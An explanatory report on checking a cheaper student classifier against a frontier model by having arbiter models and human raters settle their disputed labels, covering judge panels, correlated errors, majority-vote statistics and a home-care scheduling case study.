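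A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, calculated about 2.6 effective votes for a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt, yet the panel was more accurate than any of its members. A developer also needs human labels to find the best single judge, and may choose a poor one without them. But panels seldom beat their best member. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested many three-model panels on three benchmarks, and the majority vote beat the best member in 10%, 5% and 0.6% of them, respectively. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a majority vote of eight judges even predicted people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers less accurately than an 8-billion-parameter model trained on such preferences.

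### Votes that count for less than they seem

A majority vote counts two near-identical judges as if they were independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows how badly this can fail, using an example in which an item is equally likely to have label A or B. Judges 1 and 3 share training data and prompts, so they usually agree, while judge 2 usually differs from them. On one item, judge 1 votes for A and the other two vote for B.

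This combination is rare because the two similar judges have to disagree. It occurs on 0.48% of the items whose true label is A and 0.02% of those whose true label is B, so the probability that the label is B is 3.8%. A method given each judge's exact error rates, but which treats the judges as unrelated, would estimate these rates at 0.23% and 7.0%, and the probability of B at 96.8%. The example is artificial, since judges 1 and 3 are wrong more often than right, but the same mistake affects real panels.

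Balasubramanian and colleagues used six models as judges and estimated from their votes, without human labels, how the judges depended on one another. Compared with a majority vote, accounting for this dependence raised accuracy from 69% to 79% on toxic comments, from 80% to 90% on whether a passage answered a question, and from 60% to 68% on whether a summary was correct. These gains are larger than Kohli's results would suggest, but the standard weighting methods Kohli tested didn't model the dependence this way. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their method with majority votes, not with the best single judge, and it was still wrong on about one in five toxic comments.

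### Different kinds of model, same mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether classifiers make different mistakes from language models that reason before they answer. The classifiers were two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They were compared with three inexpensive language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models but were often no more accurate.

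Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were unrelated, about 50% would have matched, since the language models often give those answers anyway. For the Decider, the rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often, and no panel of these judges was significantly more accurate than its best member.

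Some of the repeated answers may have been reasonable. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those. Shared training may also have contributed to the repetition, because the Decider learned partly from artificial examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model in the same family as Luna.

In the messaging example, a mistake that the student and the frontier model both make never becomes a dispute, so it never reaches an arbiter. If language models usually share a classifier's most confident mistakes, the 80 disputed messages leave out many of its worst errors.

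### Forty disputed proofs

A study of mathematical proofs shows that a stronger arbiter may settle little. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used three cheap open models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, to grade 1,000 proposed solutions to 30 olympiad-style problems. Each model saw a correct solution to the problem. A human expert had already scored every proof from 0 to 7, with 6 or more counting as a pass. Under the strictest rule, a proof passed only if all three models passed it.

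This rule and the human disagreed on 121 proofs. Grayzel had GPT-5.5, a stronger model, grade a random sample of 40 of these without access to either grade.

| Dispute | Proofs | Re-graded | GPT-5.5 agreed with the cheap models | GPT-5.5 agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models passed, human failed | 45 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Cheap models failed, human passed | 76 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 121 | 40 | 18 | 22 |

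Grayzel concludes that GPT-5.5's grades did not vindicate the cheap models, but that the cheap models' disputed grades were not mostly clear-cut mistakes either. Another model's disagreement with a human grade also doesn't show that the grade is ambiguous. GPT-5.5 typically accepted the outline of a proof and then based its grade on one technical question, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Human graders have to make the same kind of decision, and greater mathematical ability doesn't settle it.

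The grading scale caused many of the disputes. The models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, while the human could also give 2 to 5. Of the 45 proofs that only the cheap models passed, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5. A model that found such a proof mostly right had to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 is a pass. Even when GPT-5.5 failed one of these proofs, as the human did, it gave 0 or 1 point, so the two still disagreed about how good the proof was.

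The sample is also small. GPT-5.5 sided with the cheap models in 18 of 40 disputes (45%), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The sample also includes more than half of the disputes of one kind and only a fifth of the other. Weighting the two kinds by their actual numbers raises the 45% to about 48%.

A larger sample would not remove the uncertainty about the arbiter. Three quite different situations produce exactly 18 votes for the cheap models:

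- GPT-5.5 is always right, and the cheap models were right on 18 proofs.
- GPT-5.5 is right 60% of the time on both kinds of dispute, and the cheap models were right on 10. It supports them on 6 of those 10 and on 12 of the other 30.
- GPT-5.5 repeats a third of the cheap models' mistakes and makes no others, and they were right on only 7. It supports them on all 7 and on 11 of the other 33.

An arbiter that guessed at random would give them 20 on average. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes the related point that a language model used alongside a human rater may fail in the same ways as the judges under study, so its agreement with the human doesn't show that it is independent of those judges. To tell these situations apart, people would have to regrade some of the disputed proofs and measure GPT-5.5's accuracy on them.

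### What a panel is still good for

Disagreement within a panel can help identify items that people should read. On MNLI, the majority vote of Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 unanimous items but on only 63.1% of the other 681. Those 681 items contained about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes. *SynthAVE* sends products with low panel agreement to human reviewers. But people should also read some of the unanimous items, since they contain the other 30 or so mistakes.

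Using a panel to shorten a list of disputes is riskier. If people review only the disputed messages that split the panel, the panel decides the rest, including any where its members make the same mistake as the teacher.

A panel can also expose some of its own errors without human help. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite separately. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is greater, they share a mistake, whichever claim is true. On the three harder datasets, this check showed that at least 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false, while the true rates were 8% to 37%. It misses cases where both models consistently get the answer backwards. The engineers could use the same check by asking in one prompt whether a message is harmful and in another whether it is safe.

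Disagreement within a panel may also mean the labelling policy is unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with three human annotators across several studies. In the studies where the annotators were more consistent, the models agreed with one annotator about 89% of the time when the other two agreed with each other, and 66% when they didn't. Much of the disagreement between models and people therefore seems to come from ambiguous texts or instructions. If a panel keeps splitting over threats between friends, for example, the engineers should check whether their definition of "harmful" covers such threats.

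A rule may also be missing when the whole panel agrees on a verdict and people disagree with it. On one set of learner essays, human raters gave one of the top two grades in 36% of cases, while Jev and the three language models did so in at most 4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, although the Decider came much closer to the human grades using the same criteria. They suggest giving the judges sample essays for each grade to see whether the gap closes.

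## Putting the disputed cases to a human vote

The engineers still have 80 disputed messages and no model they can trust to settle them, so they next ask people to vote. Several raters label each message separately, and the engineers check both models against the label that more than half of the raters chose. How much the engineers learn depends on which messages they pick, who the raters are, what the raters see, and how often the raters make mistakes.

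### Setting up the vote

The engineers should write down what counts as harmful before anyone labels anything. Raters who use their own definitions will disagree for reasons unrelated to the models. The written policy should also match the instructions in the frontier model's prompt, because otherwise the vote partly measures the difference between the two sets of instructions. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) advises collecting several labels for a small sample first and using the results to improve the instructions. This trial should use messages outside the disputed set, so that the engineers don't shape the policy around the disputes it has to settle. The policy should then stay fixed so that raters judge every disputed message by the same standard.

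Raters can label every dispute if there are 80, but if there are 8,000, the engineers should draw a random sample. If they chose the disputes that looked most interesting, or those where the student was most confident, the result would hold only for messages of that kind.

The raters should also label a random sample of the 920 messages on which the models agreed, because two models that agree can both be wrong. Makers of medical tests have a similar problem when they compare a new test with an older, imperfect one. Some used a third test to recheck only the patients on whom the first two disagreed, and counted every agreement as correct. The FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, advises against calculating error rates this way for the same reason. It says that rechecking only the disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not by how much.

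For yes-or-no labels, reviewing only the disputes shows the difference in accuracy in percentage points, but not either model's error rate. If raters correctly side with the student on 50 of the 80 disputes, the student made 30 mistakes there and the frontier model made 50. If both models were right on the other 920 messages, the frontier model made two-thirds more mistakes than the student. If both were wrong on 100 of the 920, the totals are 130 and 150, and the frontier model made only 15% more. Including messages on which the models agree also keeps raters from assuming that every message is controversial, an assumption that might lead them to look for harm in ordinary ones.

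Raters should see the message and the policy, but neither model's verdict. Even with the models' names removed, two opposite verdicts reveal that the message is disputed, and a single verdict can sway the rater. Each rater should also get the messages in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones.

Crowd workers are cheap, easy to find, and a reasonable choice for questions that ordinary users can answer, such as whether a message reads as a threat. When the answer depends on training, as with Wang's home-care decisions, the engineers need people who do the job. They can also combine the two. Dorner and Hardt suggest sending items to raters with relevant expertise, so messages full of gaming slang could go to people who play those games.

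Each rater should work alone. If raters discuss a message before voting, one confident person may determine all five votes, which then provide little more information than a single vote.

Raters also need an "unclear" option and space to give a reason, such as missing context or a gap in the policy. If they have to choose between "harmful" and "safe", a guess looks the same as a firm judgement.

If raters can answer "unclear", five of them can still tie, with two votes for each side and one undecided. The engineers could ask another rater, or leave the message unresolved and report the result twice, counting all unresolved messages first for one model and then for the other. Suppose raters favor the student on 42 of 80 disputes and the frontier model on 26, leaving 12 unresolved. The student's share is then between 42 and 54 disputes, or 53% to 68%, so it is ahead either way. The FDA suggests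 a similar double report for medical tests with equivocal results, and warns that discarding those results will probably bias the estimates.

Neither model's verdict should break a tie, because that model would then be helping to grade itself. The engineers should choose the tie rule before they see any votes, because afterwards it would be too easy to choose one that favors their own classifier.

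### How accurate a majority is

Suppose each rater is right with probability q and the raters' mistakes are unrelated. A majority of three is right if all three raters are right or exactly two are:

accuracy of three raters = q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

For five raters, the majority is right if five, four or three of them are:

accuracy of five raters = q⁵ + 5q⁴(1 − q) + 10q³(1 − q)²

| Each rater is right | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
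|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 70% of the time | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 80% of the time | 90% | 94% | 98% |

Disputed messages are often hard for people too, so the first row, where voting helps least, may be the realistic one. If each rater is right 60% of the time, it would take about 40 raters per message for the majority vote to be right 90% of the time.

As with an arbiter model, these mistakes make the contest look closer than it is. Suppose the student is right on 70 of 100 disputed messages, and three raters who are each right 60% of the time vote on every one. The majority is right on 65% of the messages, so it sides with the student on about 45 of the 70 that the student got right and about 11 of the 30 that the student got wrong. A true split of 70 to 30 therefore appears as 56 to 44. With raters who are right 80% of the time, it would appear as 66 to 34.

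If the engineers know the accuracy of the majority, a, they can reverse the calculation:

true share = (observed share − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

Here that is (0.56 − 0.352) / 0.296, or about 70%. The correction is sensitive to errors in a. If the engineers wrongly assumed that each rater was right 80% of the time, they would put the student's share at 58%. The correction also magnifies chance variation in the votes, here more than threefold.

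One way to estimate the raters' accuracy is to include some messages whose correct label is already certain. Those messages tend to be easy, however, so the estimate will probably be too high for disputes. Another way is to use the raters' agreement with each other. Two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so if they agree on a share A of the messages, then

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Agreement on 52% of messages implies that each rater is right 60% of the time, and agreement on 68% implies 80%. This assumes that the raters are equally good, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that the messages are equally hard.

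### When raters make the same mistakes

Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because some messages are harder than others. Suppose every rater gets the same half of the messages right, and each is right 60% of the time on the other half. Each rater is then right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three would be right on 82% of the messages and a majority of five on 84%, compared with 90% and 94% if every message were equally hard. In the extreme case that Dorner and Hardt describe, everyone is right on some items and everyone is wrong on the rest, so voting doesn't help.

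The raters' agreement doesn't reveal the problem. In the half-and-half example, two raters agree on 76% of the messages. From that rate, the formula above would give an accuracy of 86% for each rater and 95% for a majority of three, but the majority's true accuracy is 82%.

On some messages most people are wrong, and adding raters from the same pool makes the wrong label more likely. For example, if raters unfamiliar with a piece of slang interpret it correctly only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%.

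Like an arbiter model, raters may share one side's mistakes, such as taking banter for threats. The correction for vote errors can't fix this, because it assumes the majority is equally accurate whichever model is right.

A strict rater is strict on every message, so 80 votes by one person are not 80 independent opinions. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimates how many raters per item a reliable comparison needs. On DICES, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, the best number rose from 40 to 100 when the calculation accounted for each rater's behavior across items. On a toxicity dataset, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters labelled separate batches. The engineers should therefore divide the disputes among many people rather than give a whole batch to one fixed group.

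### One rater per message or several

Suppose the engineers can pay for 400 labels. They could get five labels for each of 80 messages or one label for each of 400. Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item is better for finding out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate, if the budget is large enough.

The reason is that extra raters improve the labels more slowly than extra items reduce the effect of chance. If one classifier is more accurate by ε, then the expected difference in their scores on single labels is

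(2q − 1)ε

With q = 0.8, a true difference of 2 points appears as 1.2 points. Taking the majority vote of three raters raises this to about 1.6 points, a factor of 1.32. But a fixed budget then covers only a third as many items, which increases chance variation in the scores by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. For any q, three raters increase the measured difference by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5, so the increase in chance variation is always larger.

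That comparison relies on approximate limits on the probability of picking the wrong classifier, so it isn't yet a proof. Dorner and Hardt proved the result with Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly unlikely outcomes become rarer as a sample grows. They also checked more than four billion combinations of settings, including small samples, and found no genuine exception.

The theorem requires each label to come from a randomly chosen rater who is more likely than not to be right about that item. Labels must also be at least as accurate on items where only the better classifier is right as on items where only the worse one is right. This second condition fails if the worse classifier has learned the raters' mistakes, and collecting more single labels could then make the worse classifier more likely to win. A similar condition applies to how much the items vary in difficulty. Dorner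 and Hardt add that, even when these conditions hold, several labels per item may be worthwhile if the developer needs an exact error rate and not just a ranking, or if new items are expensive.

The second situation can apply to disputes. Only disputes can show which model is better, and the engineers have just 80 of them. The table assumes that the student is right on 70% of the disputes and that each rater is right 60% of the time.

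| Design | Human labels | Chance that the vote favors the student |
|---|---|---|
| 80 disputes, one rater each | 80 | about 77% |
| 80 disputes, five raters each | 400 | about 92% |
| 400 disputes, one rater each | 400 | about 95% |

As the theorem predicts, 400 disputes with one rater each are best. But if there are only 80 disputes, five raters for each are much better than one.

The engineers should first check whether the supply of disputed messages is limited. At the same rate of disagreement, running both models on 4,000 more messages would produce about 320 more disputes. At the prices Wang paid for the original home-care model, that would cost between $8 and $31, probably much less than the human labels. Several raters per message make more sense if the archive is small, if the harm is so rare that new examples are hard to find, or if the engineers want to correct individual test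 labels. With only one label per message, the engineers also can't measure how often raters agree. A sensible compromise is one label for most disputes and five for a random subset.

### Raters who have seen a model's answer

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested what happens to labels when raters are shown a frontier model's verdict and asked to correct it, which can seem efficient. The study used 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, workers assigned themes to 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York, with five workers per excerpt. Some saw only the excerpt. Others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text identified as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted.

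The suggestions didn't save time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though workers who saw suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness. These workers felt more confident and adopted so many suggestions that the overall distribution of labels changed. When Schroeder and colleagues used these labels as the reference, the model's measured performance rose significantly even though its answers had not improved, because the reference now included some of those answers.

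The size of the effect is harder to judge from *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether language models treat countries evenly. Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of responses in which two countries had swapped roles in an imaginary conflict, and scored the differences from 0 to 3 on five criteria. In an early study, 20 annotators saw Claude's scores and agreed with 80.6% of them. In a later study, two annotators scored 50 pairs without seeing any scores.

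Claude's weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.74 against labels from the first study and 0.50 against the blind labels. This drop is weak evidence that showing the scores affected the labels, because the team had chosen half of the blind pairs for how much Claude and a second judge, GLM-4.7, disagreed about them. On the randomly chosen half, Claude's kappa was 0.69, and with so few pairs, a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance.

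The comparison with GLM-4.7 suggests that seeing scores from an earlier version of the Claude judge modestly biased annotators toward Claude. Claude led GLM-4.7 by 0.74 to 0.64 on labels from annotators who had seen those scores, but by only 0.69 to 0.66 on the random blind pairs, although 25 pairs are too few to establish this bias. Abboud and colleagues recognized the risk and used only the blind labels to validate the judge.

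Raters sometimes need to see an argument, for example when an error is easy to overlook. They can vote before reading it and revise their vote afterwards. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, used this order with medical experts who looked for factual errors in chatbot answers. The experts recorded a first judgement, read comments from earlier annotators and from GPT-5, and gave a final judgement. Some experts who had seen no error at first changed their minds. Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive but wrong comment could also change an expert's mind, so developers should keep both votes.

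### Disagreement that a vote can hide

A majority vote produces a label even when raters barely agree. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, the study's author, who is not an astronomer, and a professional annotation team each read 90 astronomy research questions along with summaries of later papers. Without seeing any model's labels, they decided whether each question had since received an answer, a partial answer, only renewed interest, or no attention. They chose the same label on fewer than half of the questions, with a kappa of 0.17. Two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reached a kappa of 0.60 with each other.

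The professional team's labels matched those of the five judge models about as well as they matched the author's, with kappas between 0.17 and 0.26. The study therefore attributes the low agreement to the label scheme rather than the judges. The instructions didn't specify how much evidence makes a question "substantially" answered, and the two annotators seem to have used different thresholds.

Even so, the annotators leaned the same way on the disputes between two older models. On the 42 questions where GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o disagreed, the author sided with GPT-4.1 on 19 and GPT-4o on 9, and the professional team favoured GPT-4.1 by 18 to 13. (There were four labels, so an annotator could also reject both models' answers.) Raters who disagree about individual items may still show which model is closer to human judgement, but only the author's margin was too large to put down easily to chance.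 Their labels can't support a claim like "the model is right 80% of the time", because the percentage would depend on which annotator supplied them.

Some disagreement reflects different but reasonable standards. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reanalysed HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, the workers were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

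The workers had also highlighted the words that led to their decisions, and those who chose different labels often highlighted many of the same words. In 58.2% of the pairs who disagreed about hate speech and offensiveness, at least half of the words highlighted by either worker were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. If the disagreements came from careless reading, the highlighted words should often have differed too. Muhumuza and colleagues see the overlap as a sign that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places, though with three workers per post they can't rule out mistakes.

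A two-to-one vote turns such a split into a single label, and a classifier that agrees with the outvoted worker is marked wrong. A classifier trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of the unanimous test posts but on only 58% of the others. How much this matters depends on which labels the policy treats differently. A filter that blocks both hate speech and offensive posts would be unaffected by the 42.6% of disputes that are between those two labels. In any case, the engineers should keep the vote counts and report results separately for unanimous and split votes.

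The choice of raters can also change the result. Cecil and Freedman had both medical experts and professional fact-checkers review 834 sections of chatbot answers, 95% of which earlier annotators or GPT-5 had disagreed about. The experts relied on their training, while the fact-checkers had to find published evidence. The two groups agreed in about 73% of comparisons, but mostly because both usually found an error. Their agreement was 0.18 on a scale that, like kappa, adjusts for chance.

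| Experts | Fact-checkers | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Error | 66% |
| Error | No error | 18% |
| No error | Error | 9% |
| No error | No error | 7% |

GPT-5's recall was 71% when measured against the experts' labels and 80% against the fact-checkers'. Cecil and Freedman suggest that GPT-5 may work more like someone checking published sources, while the experts also drew on clinical experience. Two experts also disagreed with each other on 19% of the sections they both reviewed, and two fact-checkers on 33%. These sections were mostly contested, so agreement might be much higher on a random sample.

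Before they recruit anyone, the engineers should therefore decide which kind of judgement the classifier has to reproduce. If both kinds matter, they can use both groups and report the results separately, since a pooled majority would partly depend on how many people they hired from each group.

### Comparing a model with individual raters

If people disagree this much, a model can't be expected to match every majority label, and the engineers need to know how well an ordinary rater would do. The fair comparison leaves out one rater at a time and measures how well that person matches the combined label of the others. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing the model's agreement with the majority to the raters' agreement with each other favors the model, because a combined label contains less random error than one person's label and is therefore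 easier to agree with.

Among 400 messages describing software changes, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a human rater on the ones people disagreed about most. When it judged how well those messages explained the reason for a change, it scored 0.63 against the combined human label on Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows any number of raters. A left-out rater scored 0.57 against the others, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 appeared to beat people only when its score was compared with the raters' agreement with each other, which was 0.40.

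Selecting contested items also distorts the results. Suppose three people score an item 1, 3 and 5. The raters who gave 1 and 5 are each three points away from the midpoint of the other two scores, while a program that gives every item a 3 matches the middle score exactly without reading the item. Choosing items because the raters disagreed therefore makes those raters look inaccurate and may make an outside scorer look accurate.

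He and colleagues tested this by putting a person in the model's place. On summaries of computer code that all three raters had scored differently, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people by 0.43 at judging whether a summary covered what the code does. When they treated one rater as the judge and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, that rater had a similar lead, 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python code. Across all the summaries, GPT-4-turbo did worse than people. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges.

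The engineers can still use disputes between the student and the frontier model to compare the two models. They shouldn't use messages that divided the raters to claim that either model is better than those raters. To test that claim, they need either a random sample or two groups of raters, one to identify the contested messages and another to label them.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the same leave-one-out idea into a test of whether a model can replace human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and a random sample of 50 to 100 items. For each annotator, the developers count how often the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the model does, so ties count for both.

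Suppose rater A and the frontier model do equally well on 75 of 100 messages, A does better on 15, and the model does better on 10. The model then does at least as well as A on 85% of messages, and A does at least as well as the model on 90%. Because people cost more, the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the person's figure. With an allowance of 10 points, the model has to exceed 80% by more than chance would explain. Its lead of 5 points isn't enough with 100 messages, so the model doesn't beat A. A model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets, and closed models such as GPT-4o passed on eight.

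To compare two models, the paper recommends the average of each model's figures across all annotators, called the average advantage probability. The engineers could calculate it for both the student and the frontier model. It measures how well a model represents the annotators, not how often it is correct, so a model that avoids a mistake most annotators make would score lower for it.

### Model error or unclear policy

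When the models disagree, one of them may be wrong, or the policy may not cover the case. Agreement among the human raters helps to distinguish these. Abboud and colleagues selected the pairs on which Claude and GLM-4.7 disagreed most. On those pairs, the two blind annotators had a kappa of 0.67 with each other, while Claude's kappa with them was 0.24. The annotators could apply the criteria to these pairs and Claude often applied them differently, so most of the problem was probably with Claude. In the astronomy study, where the human raters' kappa was 0.17, nobody could say which model was wrong.

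With five raters who also note which part of the policy they relied on, the engineers could use the following rule.

| Votes | Reasons | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 or 4–1 | Mostly the same written rule | The model on the losing side made a mistake |
| 5–0 or 4–1 | No written rule | The policy lacks a rule that people take for granted |
| 3–2, or several "unclear" | Different rules, or none | The policy is unclear |
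| 3–2, or several "unclear" | The same rule, but different readings of the message | The message is ambiguous, and neither model is clearly wrong |

If a rule is missing or unclear, the engineers should rewrite the policy and have new raters label messages of that type. If the new raters agree with each other, the wording was the problem. Before counting errors, the engineers should then have both models apply the new rule, which may mean retraining the student.

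Split votes are better evidence of an unclear policy when counted across a type of message than when taken one at a time. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, five raters will split 3–2 on about 26% of messages even when the policy is clear. If they are guessing, they will split 3–2 on about 63%. A 3–2 vote on one threat between friends is therefore weak evidence of a problem with the policy, but if about 60% of such threats split 3–2, the policy is probably unclear about how to treat them.

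Lopsided votes can also be wrong. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a 4–1 or 5–0 vote is right 99% of the time, but if each rater is right only 60% of the time, that falls to 79%. For the hardest types of message, the engineers should have someone who knows the policy well check these votes too, again without seeing either model's verdict.

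## Computing error rates from the votes

The engineers can calculate the gap in accuracy between the two models from the raters' votes on the disputes alone. To calculate each model's accuracy, they also need the votes on the sample of agreements. The calculations below treat the raters' labels as correct. If the raters make mistakes that favor neither model, the real gap is larger than the calculated one.

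### The gap in accuracy

Suppose a student and a teacher label N messages as harmful or safe. They disagree on D of them, and they agree and are both right on R. The student is right on a share w of the disputes, and with only two labels the teacher is right on all the others:

student's correct labels = R + wD

teacher's correct labels = R + (1 − w)D

Subtracting the second line from the first removes R and leaves D(2w − 1). Dividing by N gives the gap in accuracy, where d = D/N is the share of messages in dispute:

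student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy = d(2w − 1)

For the engineers' models, d is 8%. With the earlier split of 50 to 30 in the student's favor, w is 62.5%, so the gap is 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02, or 2 points.

The votes also show which kind of mistake accounts for the gap. If the student flagged F of the disputed messages as harmful and won W disputes in total, then

student's false alarms − teacher's false alarms = F − W

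student's misses − teacher's misses = D − F − W

The student's false alarms in the disputes are the flags that the raters rejected. The teacher's are the disputes that the student won by calling the message safe. The student's false alarms minus the teacher's therefore equal the student's total flags minus its total wins. In the engineers' table, the student flagged 50 of the 80 disputed messages. If it also won 50 disputes, it raised as many false alarms as the teacher and missed 20 fewer harmful messages.

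With more than two labels, both models can be wrong in a dispute, so the formula needs a separate share for each model's wins:

student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy = d(share won by the student − share won by the teacher)

Suppose the labels are "harmful", "safe" and "spam", and the raters side with the student on 40 of the 80 disputes, with the teacher on 25 and with neither on 15. The student is then more accurate by 15 messages in 1,000, or 1.5 percentage points. The two-label formula would give a gap of zero, because the raters sided with the student on half of the disputes.

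### The home-care decisions, case by case

Wang's home-care study provides real votes for this calculation. The teacher, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5.4-nano, approved or rejected each caregiver for a shift. Wang trained the student, an open 8-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-8B, on 11,621 of the teacher's recorded decisions from 17 organizations. Qwen failed to give a usable answer in 23% of cases before this training and in none afterwards.

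The table breaks down the 880 test cases, none of which were in the training data, and the scheduler's 192 reviews. Wang reports some of the counts in the table only as rates, from which the counts can be calculated.

| Decisions | Cases | Reviewed | By the scheduler's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approved | 568 | 66 | Both wrong on 7 |
| Both rejected | 235 | 49 | Both wrong on 2 |
| Only the student approved | 71 | 71 | Student right on 46, teacher on 25 |
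| Only the teacher approved | 6 | 6 | Student right on 2, teacher on 4 |

The student won 48 of the 77 disputes, so w is 62.3%. The disagreement rate d is 77/880, or 8.75%. The formula gives a gap of 0.0875 × 0.247, or 2.2 points. Wang's estimated accuracies, 88.8% for the student and 86.6% for the teacher, differ by the same amount.

The accuracies themselves depend on the cases where the models agreed. Each reviewed case that both models approved stands for 568/66, or about 8.6 cases, and each that both rejected stands for about 4.8. The nine shared errors that the scheduler found therefore represent about 70 in the full set. The student was also wrong in 29 disputes, for a total of about 99 errors in 880 cases. The teacher was wrong in 48 disputes, for a total of about 118 errors.

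The scheduler's labels also revealed a weakness in the student that the teacher's labels had hidden. The student approved 23.2% of the caregivers whom the teacher had rejected in its recorded decisions. When Wang ran the teacher again on 150 cases, it approved a similar share, 21.8%, of the caregivers it had rejected the first time. But the teacher also rejected 30.5% of those it had first approved, whereas 71 of the student's 77 disagreements with the recorded decisions were extra approvals. Wang describes the disagreement with those decisions as concentrated in false rejections, which does not fit this student's results.

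| Measured against the scheduler | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Approved caregivers the scheduler would reject | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Rejected caregivers the scheduler would approve | 2.4% | 9.8% |

The student made 71 − 48 = 23 more false approvals than the teacher and 42 fewer false rejections. Its accuracy is higher because it made 19 fewer errors overall. An agency that considers a false approval more than about 1.8 times as bad as a false rejection (42/23) would do better with the teacher.

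The training data may have contributed to this. Wang left out rejections that the teacher had not justified with a firm conflict, so the student saw fewer examples of rejection. The scheduler may also have been strict. Wang notes that people generally contact fewer caregivers than language models do, even when all the caregivers are suitable, so some of the false approvals may have been harmless.

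Only one scheduler labelled the cases, so nobody knows how often a second would have given the same labels. The study also replayed old decisions, and the student had not yet handled live requests. Wang considers a live comparison the real test of quality, since the mix of requests and the schedulers' reactions could both differ. The study used only the 880 of 1,604 cases whose prompts fitted the student's context limit, so the results may not hold for longer and perhaps more complicated cases. The scheduler judged a single recorded run of the teacher, whose verdicts often change from one run to the next. A majority vote over several runs might have beaten the student, though it would have cost several times as much.

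### Could the lead be luck?

If two models are equally accurate on a yes-or-no task, each dispute is like a coin toss, and the student should win about half. The exact binomial test calculates how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as lopsided as the real one. For a student that won W of D disputes, with W more than half,

p = 2 × [C(D, W) + C(D, W + 1) + … + C(D, D)] / 2^D

where C(D, k) is the number of ways to choose which k disputes the student wins. The factor of 2 covers equally large leads for the teacher. Statisticians know this as the exact form of McNemar's test. For Wang's split of 48 to 29, p is 0.040, so two equally accurate models would produce a split this uneven about 4% of the time.

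The test excludes cases where the two models agree, because those cases can't favor either model. This makes it much more sensitive than comparing two overall accuracies. If Wang had measured 88.8% and 86.6% on two separate sets of 880 cases, a standard test would have given a p-value of about 0.17.

Even so, the result is fragile. If the scheduler had sided with the teacher on one more case, the split would have been 47 to 30 and p would have been about 0.07. Wang's 95% confidence interval for the student's share of the disputes is 51% to 72%, which corresponds to an accuracy gap of 0.2 to 3.9 points. The test also assumes that the disputes are unrelated, and Wang acknowledges that cases from the same organization or batch may not be. If one unusual shift produced several disputes, the test would count them as several pieces of evidence when they are closer to one.

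The engineers can calculate in advance how many disputes they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true share w at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5)]²

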